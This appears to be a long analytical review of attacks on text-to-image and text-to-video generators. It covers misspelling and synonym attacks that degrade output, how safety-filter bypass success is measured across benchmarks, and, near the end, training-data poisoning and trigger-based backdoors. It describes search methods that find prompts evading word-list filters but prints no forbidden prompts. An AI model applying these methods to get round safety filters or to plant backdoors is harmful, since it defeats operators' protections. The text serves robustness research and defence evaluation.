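In one example with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 of 400 random misspellings of a caption were harmless, and the other 13% or so were harmful. That caption was more robust than most. Across 36 randomly chosen captions, the tests before the final stage found an average of about 103 harmful misspellings and 266 harmless ones per caption. If each caption had 400 misspellings, as in the example, about 31 were left for the final stage, and between 26% and 34% of the total were harmful, depending on how those 31 were classified. The results varied widely between captions.

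The example caption met the researchers' robustness target of at least 80% harmless misspellings when they misspelled 10% of the words, but not when they misspelled 20%.

Under the statistical test, a misspelling counts as harmful if it causes a detectable drop in the scores, even a small one. So some of the "harmful" misspellings may have produced pictures that a user would accept and that Gao and colleagues' human raters would not have counted as failures.

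Zhang, Tang and colleagues discarded every misspelling that moved CLIP's text embedding too far from the original, because they took a large move as a sign that the meaning had changed. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses CLIP's text encoder to encode the prompt. If a typo stops the encoder from recognising "dog", the embedding moves a long way, even though any human reader would still understand the word. Discarding that typo removes a failure that the test is supposed to count.

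Even a one-in-four risk would be manageable for a user who notices that the dog is missing and corrects the typo. It matters more when software passes on misspelled text and nobody checks the image. Whether a failure that needs no attacker counts as a security problem is a separate question.

Other researchers have since made text errors a routine part of testing. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) draws on Gao and colleagues and compares CLIP scores before and after various changes to the prompt, some made by simple programs and some by language models. *RT2I-Bench* (Glentis and colleagues, 2026) combines several attacks in one benchmark, and the most effective succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the generators tested.

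### When the changed picture may be correct

One of Gao and colleagues' sample edits of the prompt about the red ball changes "red" to "read". Since "read" is an ordinary English word, a generator that no longer draws a red ball has arguably not made an error. Zhang and colleagues extend this objection to the whole method, because altering keywords such as "astronaut" and "horse" changes the prompt's meaning considerably and makes it unclear whether the picture should stay the same. The survey recommends smaller changes to less important words, such as writing "helloo" for "hello".

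The objection applies to some of the edits but not others, because an altered keyword sometimes keeps its meaning. The table separates the cases, using the prompt about the red ball as an example.

| Edit | How a reader would understand it | Should the picture change? |
|---|---|---|
| "ball" to "baall" | As "ball", with a typo | No |
| "red" to "read" | Probably as "red", since "a read ball" makes no sense | Preferably not |
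| "ball" to "bell" | As a request for a red bell | Yes |

The last example comes from Zhang, Tang and colleagues, who use it to explain why they filter their misspellings. A generator cannot know that someone who wrote "a red bell on green grass" wanted a ball. But a system with good English could use the rest of the sentence to work out what the writer meant by "read". Failing to do so is a weakness, though a less serious one than failing to recognise "baall".

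Moving the errors to unimportant words, as the survey suggests, would avoid the objection but make the test much less informative. Misspelling "under" may hardly change the picture because the word contributed so little to it. People misspell important words too, and those are the errors that could keep them from getting the picture they wanted. A better criterion for choosing errors is whether a person could still recover the word.

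Gao and colleagues' success rate doesn't separate these cases. Their raters compare every picture with the original text, so a flawless drawing of a bell would count as a successful attack on the prompt about the ball. The CLIP score has the same limitation. An unknown share of the 84.34% may therefore be pictures that correctly follow the altered prompt.

Later researchers restricted the edits more tightly. Chanakya and colleagues (2024) introduced the ban on edits that create new English words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adopted it and also describe other restrictions from research on text classifiers. Some researchers only allow replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. Others don't change the first and last letters of each word, or don't change short words at all, a rule that might have protected "red".

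Misspellings can do serious damage without spelling another English word, which suggests that changed meanings are not the main reason for the damage. With the ban on new words in place, Abad Rocamora and colleagues' two edits lowered the CLIP score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.085, compared with 0.044 for Gao and colleagues' almost three edits without it. The experiments used different prompts, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues had the advantage of searching with the text encoder, so the comparison can't show how much the ban weakens an attack.

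The same objection applies more strongly to replacing whole words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose to work with single characters partly for this reason, citing a study of text classifiers by Hou and colleagues (2023) in which 56.5% of the attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

Another way to avoid the problem is to build prompts that must mean the same thing. *MetaLogic* (2025) compares the pictures generated from logically equivalent descriptions, such as "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat". In tests of DALL·E 3 and Flux, another recent generator, the pictures failed to match for 54% of the pairs that differed only in this kind of reordering, and for 86% of the pairs built on the distributive law, where one description groups the same elements differently from the other. Common errors included missing, duplicated and misplaced objects.

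None of these pairs involves a misspelling, so they test a different weakness from the one Gao and colleagues studied. A mismatch between two pictures also doesn't show which one is wrong. But nobody can dismiss these failures by saying that the user asked for something else.

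## Which part of the generator fails, and whether newer models still do

A misspelled prompt can cause a failure in either the text encoder or the denoising process. The encoder may fail to encode a misspelling of "ball" correctly, so that the denoising network receives no usable vector for the word. Or the encoder may produce nearly the right vectors, and the denoising process may turn the small error into a large difference in the picture. The second explanation is plausible because classifier-free guidance amplifies the prompt's effect at each step.

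The answer affects what a developer should repair. A better encoder would solve the first problem but only reduce the second.

### Attacking the two parts separately

Gao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing misspellings for Stable Diffusion:

- **Encoder only.** The attacker picks the misspelling whose CLIP text embedding is least similar to that of the original prompt, and ignores the pictures.
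- **Diffusion process only.** The attacker looks for a misspelling that CLIP's text encoder still places close to the original prompt, but whose pictures match that prompt badly.
- **Both.** The attacker uses the objectives from the main study, such as the t-test, which put no such condition on the text embedding.

For the second attack, they maximise

[α · g(c′) − β · (1/N) Σᵢ h(xᵢ)] · g(c),

where g and h are CLIP's text and image embeddings, xᵢ are the N pictures from the misspelled prompt c′, c is the original prompt, and α and β are weights. The value rises when the two texts are similar and falls when the pictures match the original text.

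Gao and colleagues misspelled up to 80% of the words in 50 prompts written by ChatGPT and 50 photo captions. At each misspelling rate, they averaged the similarity between the misspelled and original texts, and the CLIP score between the pictures and the original text. They then fitted a line to these averages, whose slope is the drop in CLIP score for each point of text similarity lost. With typos in the ChatGPT prompts, they report slopes of 0.21 for the encoder-only attack and 0.46 for the diffusion-only attack.

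These numbers are uncertain because Gao and colleagues contradict themselves. They write that the encoder-only attack has the steepest line and the diffusion-only attack the flattest, but their values above imply the opposite. They also put the largest difference between the slopes at 0.15, although 0.46 − 0.21 is 0.25. They conclude that attacking the diffusion process does more damage for a given change in the text, which only makes sense if the diffusion-only attack has the steeper slope.

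Even then, the experiment doesn't show which part of the generator fails. The denoising network receives the prompt only through the encoder, so a misspelling that didn't change the encoder's output couldn't change the picture. The attacker in this test holds a single CLIP vector for the whole text steady, but Stable Diffusion passes on a vector for every token. A misspelling might barely change the whole-text vector and still ruin the vector for "ball".

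The diffusion-only attack also selects misspellings that combine similar text with bad pictures, which would tend to produce a steep slope whichever part of the generator was responsible. It is safer to conclude that the similarity of two text embeddings does not fully predict the damage.

A more direct test is to replace one part and keep the other. Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced SDXL's text encoders with ones they had trained to tolerate character edits. When one or more characters were edited, the pictures matched the captions significantly better than with the original encoders, so the encoder accounts for at least part of the damage. But their attacker chose edits that disturb the encoder, so the experiment could not reveal failures that begin later in the generator.

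### Failures with correctly spelled words

Du and colleagues had to make the choice of words continuous so that they could use gradients through the whole generator. Their attacker keeps a table of weights, one for each vocabulary word at each position, and a function called Gumbel-Softmax turns the weights into a blend of word vectors. The attacker then adjusts the weights using the gradient of the classifier's score for the resulting picture. As a setting called the temperature approaches zero, the blend approaches a single real word.

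A mask keeps the name of the requested object unchanged. Two other terms in the objective favour fluent text and a meaning close to the original. After 100 rounds, the attacker draws 100 candidate prompts from the weights and keeps those whose pictures the classifier gets wrong.

The search succeeded for 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones, while random changes succeeded for 79.2% and 41.4%. The search added about 12 percentage points on short prompts and 40 on long ones. Short prompts such as "A photo of a silver salmon" were easy to disrupt with random changes alone.

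Gao and colleagues' 84.34% is also a share of prompts, not the per-prompt ratio described earlier. They count a prompt as a success when the misspelling lowers its consistency rating by more than 1, and they exclude prompts whose rating rises by more than 1. The figure therefore doesn't show how many pictures per prompt went wrong.

From the successful attacks, Du and colleagues identified four patterns of failure.

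Replacing "peak" with "peafowl" in a description of a mountain with steep slopes and a peak made the mountain disappear from the picture. The researchers' explanation is that some objects take shape in fewer denoising steps than others, and the faster object determines the outline. To rule out confusion between the words, they encoded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately and joined the two embeddings. The resulting picture still showed almost nothing of the mountain.

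**Similar outlines.** Du and colleagues tried to explain the feather shaped like a silver salmon. They ran the first eight steps with a prompt for the salmon alone, then switched to a prompt for a feather. The result closely resembled the picture from the combined prompt. When they switched to a magician instead, no magician appeared, presumably because a magician's outline is very different from a salmon's.

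When a word has two meanings, the rest of the prompt can change which one the model draws. "A photo of a bat" produced the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced a baseball bat. Many English speakers would read the second prompt the same way, so the baseball bat is arguably correct.

In a long description of clogs, replacing the earlier word "footwear" with the name of another object removed the clogs from the picture, but replacing the later word "Dutch" with the same name did not. This fits how CLIP's encoder works, since a later word can't change the vectors of earlier ones. For some other objects, though, the later replacement was the damaging one, which this doesn't explain.

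The mountain and salmon tests are the best evidence that denoising contributes to the failures. In both, the encoder processed each prompt separately, so it could not have mixed up the objects. But these are only a few examples, and all of them use correctly spelled nouns whose objects compete for space in the picture. For a misspelled word, the encoder is still the more likely cause.

Some of the attack prompts also worked on Midjourney and DALL·E 2, though Du and colleagues give only example pictures.

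### Estimating the risk from random errors

The success rate of a search for the worst misspelling overstates the risk from a random one, sometimes by a lot. If 30% of misspellings are harmful, five random attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one that is (1 − 0.7⁵). An attack can therefore succeed on most prompts even though most typos are harmless.

ProTIP, the method by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, estimates what share of a prompt's random misspellings are harmless and attaches a statistical guarantee. The user sets a target, for example that at least 80% should be harmless, with 95% confidence. The program tests one misspelling at a time. After each test, it subtracts a margin of error from the harmless share so far. If the result reaches 80%, the prompt passes and testing stops. If the result is still below 80% when the program reaches its testing limit, the prompt fails.

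The usual margin, from a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality, requires the user to fix the number of tests in advance. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would produce too many passes. ProTIP uses a wider margin that remains valid at every check:

ε = √{[0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/σ) / 1.8] / n}

Here n is the number of misspellings tested so far, and σ is the accepted chance of error, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The formula gives a margin of about 0.24 after 100 misspellings and 0.12 after 400.

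Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that one caption reached the 80% target after 70 to 100 misspellings. This is impossible with the printed formula, which would guarantee only 76% even if all 100 misspellings were harmless. The program may have used a smaller margin than the paper gives, so the stated confidence levels need checking. The estimated shares don't depend on the margin.

Even a correct margin of error covers only the chance variation in which misspellings the program drew. It leaves out errors in the "harmful" and "harmless" labels, which can come from the statistical test or from the CLIP scores the test uses.

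The same experiments compare three generators on 36 captions, with one word in ten misspelled. Before the final stage of testing, an average of 108 misspellings per caption were harmful for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 103 for version 1.5, and 112 for SDXL-Turbo, a faster and more recent model. These differences are small compared with the variation between captions, and they give no sign that the newer model handles typos better.

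### A stronger attack on an old model

Attacks on the encoder continued to improve. CAHS-Attack (Xia et al., November 2025) searches in two stages, guided only by the similarity between text embeddings.

The first stage is a genetic algorithm that replaces exactly three characters in the prompt, as in "bic)cle" for "bicycle". Each mutation either changes one of the replacements or moves it elsewhere and restores the original character. The second stage uses Monte Carlo tree search to add three characters to the end of the prompt. It builds the ending one character at a time, completes each partial ending at random several times, and continues from the promising ones. Standard tree search averages the results of these completions. Xia and colleagues also save the most damaging one, so that a rare but effective ending isn't lost.

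On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack worked on the long prompts that had withstood the older five-character attack. It lowered their average CLIP score from 0.318 to 0.253, half the drop it caused for short prompts. FID, which started at about 18 for both, rose to 118.9 for short prompts and 79.3 for long ones.

The tree search contributed little to the lower CLIP scores. When Xia and colleagues put three hash signs after the altered prompts instead of using the search, the scores rose from 0.149 to 0.160 for short prompts and from 0.253 to 0.257 for long ones.

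Xia and colleagues conclude that the weakness of Stable Diffusion stems from CLIP's text encoder, but they ran no comparison in which only the encoder or only the denoising network changed. Their attack shows that large disturbances of the encoder spoil the pictures. Smaller disturbances may not spoil them. When Xia and colleagues reran Du and colleagues' method on long prompts, text similarity fell to 0.781, yet the pictures matched the prompts slightly better than without an attack (0.331 against 0.318).

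Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022. A stronger attack on it shows that its weakness was worse than earlier searches had found, but doesn't show whether later generators share that weakness.

### Video generators with larger encoders

Evidence on other encoders comes from text-to-video models, which generate short clips from a prompt in much the same way. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them. ModelScope, which builds on Stable Diffusion, uses CLIP's text encoder. CogVideoX and Open-Sora use T5, a language model trained on text, and HunyuanVideo uses an encoder based on Llama, a larger language model.

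One attack replaces up to three words with synonyms from a dictionary database. The other generates a video for each of 64 random candidate words, then uses the results to choose one to put in front of the prompt. For comparison, Li and colleagues adapted Zhuang and colleagues' five-character attack to each model's encoder.

They used a video version of the CLIP score to measure how well each video matches the original prompt, rescaled so that a cosine similarity of 0.364 counts as 100. The table gives the average scores, and for the five-character attack it includes only the most successful of the three search methods.

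| Generator | Text encoder | Original prompt | Five characters added | Synonyms | One word in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 81.1 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 80.1 | 77.7 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 83.0 | 82.2 | 58.8 | 61.6 |

The larger encoders did not prevent the damage. Synonyms lowered the score by 24 to 27 points on all four models, and the added word lowered it by 21 to 30.

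The five added characters had little effect, even on ModelScope, which uses a CLIP encoder. They lowered its video score by only about 3 points, while the added word lowered it by 25. Li and colleagues found that the five characters moved the prompt's embedding by an average of 0.14 to 0.26, depending on the search method, and the word moved it by 0.21. Within each search method, the distance moved had almost no correlation with the damage (rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.08).

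Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to judge the finished video, because changes in the encoder's output don't predict the result. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' view that the encoder accounts for only part of the failure, though the two attacks differ in other ways.

The meaning of the added word seems to cause part of the damage. In one example, putting "diffuser" in front of a prompt about a cyclist racing through a city makes the cyclist and bicycle disappear. The added word names another object, much as in Du and colleagues' prompt with the peafowl. Nouns were especially common among the most damaging words, and misspelling the added word reduced the damage on ModelScope from 25.1 to 19.8 points.

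The attacker also picks the worst of 64 videos, while the five-character search doesn't use any. With only 8 candidates, the added word lowered the ModelScope score by 11.9 points, less than half the drop with 64. A word chosen without checking any videos would do even less damage.

Some synonyms also change the meaning of the prompt. One prompt replaces "panda" with "ailurus", but Ailurus is the red panda's genus. Other failures occur even though the meaning stays the same. CogVideoX left out the panda when "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris" became "a panda drink coffee in a cafe in Paris".

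### Prompt rewriting and current generators

Li and colleagues also ran versions of both attacks that aimed to remove motion from the videos. They measured motion as how far things moved between frames. Adding one word lowered measured motion by about 92% for ModelScope and Open-Sora and by 75% for CogVideoX, but by only 41% for HunyuanVideo.

They credit HunyuanVideo's prompt rewriting, in which a language model rephrases the user's text before generation, and claim that it "effectively neutralizes" the added word. That claim is too strong, because the system still lost 41% of its motion score. Rewriting is a plausible explanation for HunyuanVideo's greater robustness, but the model also differs from the others in its encoder and design. They did not test it with rewriting switched off, so the results don't show how much rewriting contributes.

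Testers sometimes try to prevent prompt rewriting from affecting their results. *MetaLogic* began every DALL·E 3 prompt with an instruction to use the text as it was. The failure rates it reports for logically equivalent prompts may therefore differ from those ordinary users would see.

Tests with spelling errors on newer image generators are harder to interpret. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025) tests Stable Diffusion 3 on prompts with errors such as "phto" for "photo" and "dgo" for "dog". It compares the original model with two modified versions, and the highest-scoring of the three changes from one misspelled prompt to the next. The comparison also doesn't show how much a typo harms the picture relative to the correct spelling.

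*Imag-Eval* (August 2026) tests the opposite skill, which is drawing a misspelled word that the user wants in the picture, for example on a sign. The generators made larger errors with such text than with correctly spelled text at most levels of difficulty. In 30% of the failures examined, they drew a different misspelling from the one requested. A system could fail this test and still understand misspelled requests, or the reverse.

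These studies do not show how current commercial generators respond to an accidental typo. Xia and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested only models they could run themselves. Zhang, Tang and colleagues left out DALL·E 3 and Midjourney because ProTIP needs so many pictures. A commercial system with a capable language model may recognise "grsas" as "grass" before generation starts, but the weaknesses of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are not evidence of whether it does.

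## Safety filter bypass: what counts as success and how often it happens

Filter bypass is harder to score than a degradation attack because a successful attack has to meet three conditions. The request has to get past the safety checks, the picture has to contain something forbidden, and it has to show what the attacker wanted. Some studies require all three and others only one or two, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which conditions it includes.

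### The conditions for success

Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakDiffBench*, describe the system under attack as a check on the prompt, a generator, and a check on the finished image. Let c* be the forbidden request, c′ the prompt the attacker sends in its place, and x the resulting picture. If each condition has the value 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, their definition of success comes down to

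pass(c′, x) · forbidden(x) · match(x, c*) = 1.

- **Pass:** both checks let the attempt through.
- **Forbidden:** the picture contains something the operator prohibits.
- **Match:** the picture shows what the forbidden request asked for.

If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so an attack meant to produce a violent scene fails if the image is harmless, even though no check stopped it.

Researchers disagree about whether the picture must match the attacker's original request. The survey by Zhang and colleagues requires only that the prompt gets past the safeguards and the picture contains malicious content. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also requires the picture's similarity to the original request to exceed a threshold. The looser definition suits an operator, for whom any forbidden picture is a breach, whatever the attacker intended. The 1.09% in OpenAI's test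 of its own image generator is a rate of this kind. The stricter definition is better for comparing attacks, because an attack that produces arbitrary gore gives the attacker little control.

What counts as forbidden also depends on the operator's rules. Both benchmarks treat recognisable pictures of political leaders as violations. An operator that allows such pictures would count fewer violations in the same results.

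### The reverse of a degradation attack

Gao and colleagues' attack starts from an ordinary request c and maximises the change in the pictures, D(p(x|c′), p(x|c)), while keeping the change in the wording, d(c, c′), within a limit ε. In a bypass, the picture has to stay forbidden and close to the request, but the wording can change completely as long as the filter accepts it.

| | Degradation attack | Filter bypass |
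|---|---|---|
| Original request | Ordinary | Forbidden |
| Wording | Stays close to the original | Can change completely |
| Picture | Moves away from the request | Stays close to the request |
| Safety filter | Not part of the objective | Has to accept both prompt and picture |

Both attacks rely on a mismatch between two interpretations of the same text. After a degradation attack, a person would still understand the prompt correctly, but the generator's output no longer matches it. After a bypass, the filter classifies the request as harmless, but the generator still produces the forbidden content.

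### One experiment, several percentages

The choice of measure can greatly change the reported success of an attack. Suppose an attacker sends 100 prompts, the filter lets 90 of them through, and 20 of those produce a forbidden picture. The bypass rate is 90% and the attack success rate is 20%.

Some researchers might instead report successes as a share of the prompts that passed, which gives 20 out of 90, or 22%. This share can be misleading when filters differ. If a stricter filter let only 25 prompts through, and the same 20 produced forbidden pictures, the share would rise to 80% even though the number of breaches hadn't changed.

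If only 12 of the 20 forbidden pictures show what the attacker asked for, the success rate under the strict definition is 12%. The same experiment has therefore produced figures of 90%, 22%, 20% and 12%, all of them correct.

Published work has this problem too. Jin and colleagues include the match in their definition of a successful attack, but the formula in the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* omits it and counts every prompt that passes both checks and produces a picture the judge labels harmful. The benchmark reports the match separately, as an alignment score.

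The omission can make a considerable difference. In one attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 4.75% of the prompts passed both checks, and the judge counted all of them as successes. The alignment score was 58.42%. The printed formula for this score divides by all attack prompts, but the reported values fit a score calculated only from prompts that passed. If so, only about 2.8% (0.0475 × 0.5842) of all attack prompts met the full definition.

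### A degradation attack as a baseline

Researchers who test filters often include older attacks for comparison, such as Zhuang and colleagues' attack, which adds five characters to the prompt. As originally designed, that attack is poorly suited to bypassing filters because it pushes the prompt's embedding away from the user's request. If the request is for forbidden content, the picture tends to move away from that content.

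An altered prompt can pass the filter because it has lost most of its original meaning. The generator draws something harmless and the image check correctly accepts it, but the attempt still counts towards the bypass rate. In the invented example, 70 of the 90 prompts that passed did so this way. Reporting only the bypass rate would make the attack look very effective, even though most of the prompts that passed no longer produced what the attacker wanted.

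The original method also leaves the user's words in place, so a filter that searches for forbidden words would still find any the user typed. To make the comparison fairer, testers can change the objective so that the search moves towards a forbidden request instead of away from an ordinary one, but this modifies the attack, so the results are weak evidence about the original.

*AdvI2I* (2024) reports results for a baseline labelled QF, apparently Zhuang and colleagues' query-free attack. Its success rate was 68% without a filter and between 16% and 28% behind four different filters. Such figures are hard to interpret without a control, because the added characters may have contributed little if the same requests often produced forbidden pictures without them.

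### How the judge changes the result

Most studies leave the decision about whether a picture is forbidden to software, which makes two kinds of error. It misses some forbidden pictures and flags some harmless ones. If N pictures include F forbidden ones, the number the judge can be expected to report is

t · F + f · (N − F),

where t is the share of forbidden pictures it recognises and f the share of harmless pictures it wrongly flags.

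Jin and colleagues measured both shares on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless generated images that human annotators had labelled. The last column of the table applies their results to the invented example's 90 pictures, 20 of which are forbidden.

| Judge | Harmful images recognised | Harmless images flagged | Expected count (true number: 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 19 |
| Q16, an image classifier | 41.0% | 6.4% | 13 |
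| OpenAI's moderation tool | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1 |

Changing the judge could therefore reduce the reported success rate from 19% to 1% for the same pictures. GPT-4o comes close to the true number partly because its errors cancel out. It misses about three forbidden pictures and flags about two harmless ones.

How many unsafe images a detector recognises also depends on the type of content. In tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, a detector for sexual images recognised 97.8% of explicit pictures but only 2.6% of pictures of weapons and conflict. Q16 recognised 10.5% of the explicit pictures and 79.2% of those showing weapons and conflict. A study that used the first detector on violent images would miss almost all successful attacks.

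More specific instructions can improve a judge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model that can interpret images and text. When they gave it only a general definition of each category, it recognised 71.0% of the forbidden pictures on average, but 2.4% of those showing illegal trade. The figures rose to 91.8% and 86.0% when they told it which details to look for in each picture. Those details come from human notes on pictures generated from the same prompt, so this judge partly tests whether the picture matches the prompt, and it may not count a picture that is forbidden for an unrelated reason.

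The judge also has to differ from the filter. If an operator used GPT-4o to check finished images and a researcher used it in the same way to judge them, the measured success rate would always be zero, because GPT-4o would already have accepted every image that got through, including the harmful ones it had missed.

### Repeated attempts and mislabelled prompts

Bypass studies often count a prompt as a success if it produces at least one forbidden picture, so a study's success rate depends on how many pictures the testers generate for each prompt. If each picture has a 20% chance of being forbidden, the chance of getting at least one is 36% with two pictures and 89% with ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

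This calculation assumes that all prompts are equally likely to work. If 20 prompts in 100 always produced a forbidden picture and the others never did, more attempts per prompt would leave the success rate at 20%. Readers can distinguish these cases if a study reports both the share of pictures that are forbidden and the share of prompts that produce at least one.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to wrongly flag a harmless image. GPT-4o flagged 2.9% of harmless images. If its errors were independent, a prompt that produced ten harmless images would have a 25% chance (1 − 0.971¹⁰) of counting as a successful attack, because one wrongly flagged image is enough.

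The choice of prompts can distort the results. Many studies use I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users that its creators associated with inappropriate images. Human annotators working with Jin and colleagues classified 36.3% of these prompts as safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% as copyright problems, a category the original labels did not include.

A perfect filter should let the safe prompts through, so a study that treated all of I2P as attack prompts would record a bypass rate of at least 36% for that filter. I2P is still in use, however. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes all 4,703 prompts as jailbreak prompts (prompts intended to get round safety measures) and uses them to test four recent open models.

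### Results from JailbreakDiffBench

In their attack test, Jin and colleagues used 400 forbidden requests on subjects such as violence, hate and illegal activities. They excluded copyright because reviewers would have struggled to verify the results. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, and an image classifier checked the pictures. GPT-4o then judged whether the pictures were harmful.

Two of the five attacks used a language model to reword the request, and the other three searched automatically for altered wording. The table gives the lowest and highest results across seven openly available generators.

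| Type of attack | Bypass rate | Attack success rate | Success confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording by a language model (two attacks) | 49.75–58.50% | 1.75–8.25% | 1.25–8.00% |
| Automated search (three attacks) | 0.50–8.25% | 0.50–8.25% | 0–8.25% |

The rewording attacks show that a prompt can bypass the filter without succeeding. In one of them, 228 of the 400 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed both checks, but only 33 produced a picture that the judge considered harmful. According to the judge, the other 195 produced nothing the filter should have stopped. Jin and colleagues also conclude that evading detection doesn't always lead to harmful content.

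The search attacks got far fewer prompts past the filter, but the judge rated all of those prompts as successes. Ranking the attacks by bypass rate would therefore make the rewording attacks look several times more dangerous than the best search attack, even though they had similar success rates.

Human review lowered the success rates by at most half a percentage point, so the automatic judge's false alarms had little effect on the totals. The review could not add harmful pictures that the judge missed, because an attack counts as confirmed only if both the judge and the reviewers consider the picture harmful.

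Jin and colleagues' results don't support their claim that two older generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL 0.9, tend to have higher bypass rates than newer ones. HunyuanDiT, a newer model, had the highest rate at 58.50%, while SDXL 0.9 had 54.75% under the same attack. There is little reason to expect large differences, because the prompt check works the same way whichever generator follows it.

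Differences in success rate are also hard to interpret. Most of the generators are within a few percentage points of each other, and with 400 prompts, a rate of 6% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

The test used one combination of checks, and its image classifier was not the strongest available. In the separate test on labelled images, the classifier recognised 53.5% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4o recognised 86.4%. With a better classifier, fewer attacks would probably have succeeded. The results apply to open models with checks that the researchers added, not to commercial services with their own safeguards.

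### Results from T2I-RiskyPrompt

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 6,432 prompts in six broad categories and 14 narrower ones. They started with 12,251 prompts, used language models to clarify the wording, and removed prompts that were too similar to others. They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded the prompts that didn't produce the intended forbidden content.

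Their main measure, the risk ratio, is the share of prompts for which the judge flags at least one of two pictures. On eight open generators without an added filter, the average risk ratio ranged from 77.4% for PixArt to 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. These figures measure how often the generators produce forbidden pictures when someone asks for them directly. They are not bypass rates, because there was no added filter to bypass.

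Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable generators carry greater risks because they follow instructions better. The selection of prompts weakens this conclusion, because Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX had already produced forbidden pictures from the prompts that stayed in the benchmark. Their high scores are therefore partly a result of the selection. Three other recent models, which played no part in the selection, also scored between 88% and 91%, so the pattern may still be real. However, these scores could also mean that recent models resemble one another and respond to the same prompts.

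The filter tests used only Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without a filter, its risk ratio was 79.0%. The table shows the results with four filters, separately and together. The attack test used 700 prompts, 50 drawn from each of the 14 narrower categories. The last column shows the range across five attacks.

| Filter | Full set, no attack | Sample of 700, no attack | Sample of 700, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
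| List of forbidden words | 11.9% | 2% | 10–64% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% | 19% | 23–52% |
| Classifier for sexual images | 66.2% | 67% | 71–79% |
| Q16 image classifier | 51.0% | 47% | 53–58% |
| All four together | 8.9% | 0% | 3–25% |

The last column can only be interpreted alongside the column without an attack. With the classifier for sexual images in place, the strongest attack had a risk ratio of 79%, but unaltered prompts already had 67%, so the attack added only 12 percentage points. Most of that 67% is due to the filter's narrow scope, because the benchmark also covers violence, logos, cartoon characters and other content that this classifier was not designed to detect. Rando and colleagues had found the same kind of gap in Stable Diffusion's original filter.

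The word list blocked nearly all the unaltered prompts in the sample, but one attack raised the risk ratio from 2% to 64%. This attack avoids the listed words and searches for other text whose embedding has a similar meaning. Against the text classifier, which works with embeddings, the same attack raised the ratio only from 19% to 23%. When Jin and colleagues tested text filters on prompts from this attack, a word list recognised 13% of them, while the best classifiers and language models recognised more than 98%.

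The word list performs well without an attack partly because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compiled it from the benchmark's own prompts and included the names of all the politicians, logos and cartoon characters in them. An operator would not have such a list for requests users have not yet written. The clearer wording of the prompts probably helped both text filters too, because it made the forbidden content more explicit.

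Two rows of the table also show an unexplained gap between the full set and the sample. The word list left a risk ratio of 11.9% on the full set but 2% on the sample, and the combined filter left 8.9% on the full set but 0% on the sample. Both columns weight the 14 categories equally, so weighting doesn't explain the gaps, and chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large in a random sample of 700. The sample may have been easier to block than the full set. If so, the attacks' results on the sample don't carry over directly to the full set.

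Four of the five attacks also appear in *JailbreakDiffBench*, where they had success rates of 1.75% to 8.25%. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the same four reached risk ratios of 3% to 9% against all four filters together. These ranges are closer than one would expect, given that the prompts, filters, judges and generators all differ, and some of the agreement may be coincidence.

The fifth attack, which *JailbreakDiffBench* did not test, reached 25%. Several of the researchers behind *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also developed that attack, so an independent test would be useful. If the figure holds up, it would show how quickly success rates measured with older attacks can become underestimates. Even the highest rate from a fixed set of attacks is only a lower bound, because an attacker can choose or invent others.

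## Attacks through training data and protective image noise

The attacks covered so far change the prompt. An attacker can also change the generator, so that an ordinary prompt produces a wrong or forbidden picture. A filter that checks prompts would find nothing in it to block.

### Poisoning and backdoors

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures. Poisoning means adding harmful examples to this training data. If enough pictures of cats have the caption "a dog", the model learns to draw a cat when asked for a dog.

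A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular trigger, such as an odd symbol in the prompt. When the trigger appears, the model produces a picture the attacker chose in advance. Otherwise it works normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The chosen picture can be useless or forbidden, so a backdoor can be used either to spoil the output or to bypass the safety filter.

In *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, Truong, Dang and Le (2024) trace the danger to two common practices. Developers train on data from many open sources, which may include poisoned examples, and they download finished models from public platforms such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can offer a manipulated copy. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes a less direct attack. Some developers use software to write captions, and an attacker who poisons that software can corrupt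 the training data without supplying any pictures.

Poisoning doesn't need a trigger. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), researchers added a logo to training pictures so that the generator would later draw it without being asked. Participants reviewed 25 altered pictures and 25 originals and seldom spotted the altered ones. GPT-4o rejected the altered pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected originals. An unrequested logo may leave the rest of the picture intact and break no safety rule, so this attack doesn't fit well as either spoiling the picture or bypassing the safety filter.

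### Corrupting one concept with Nightshade

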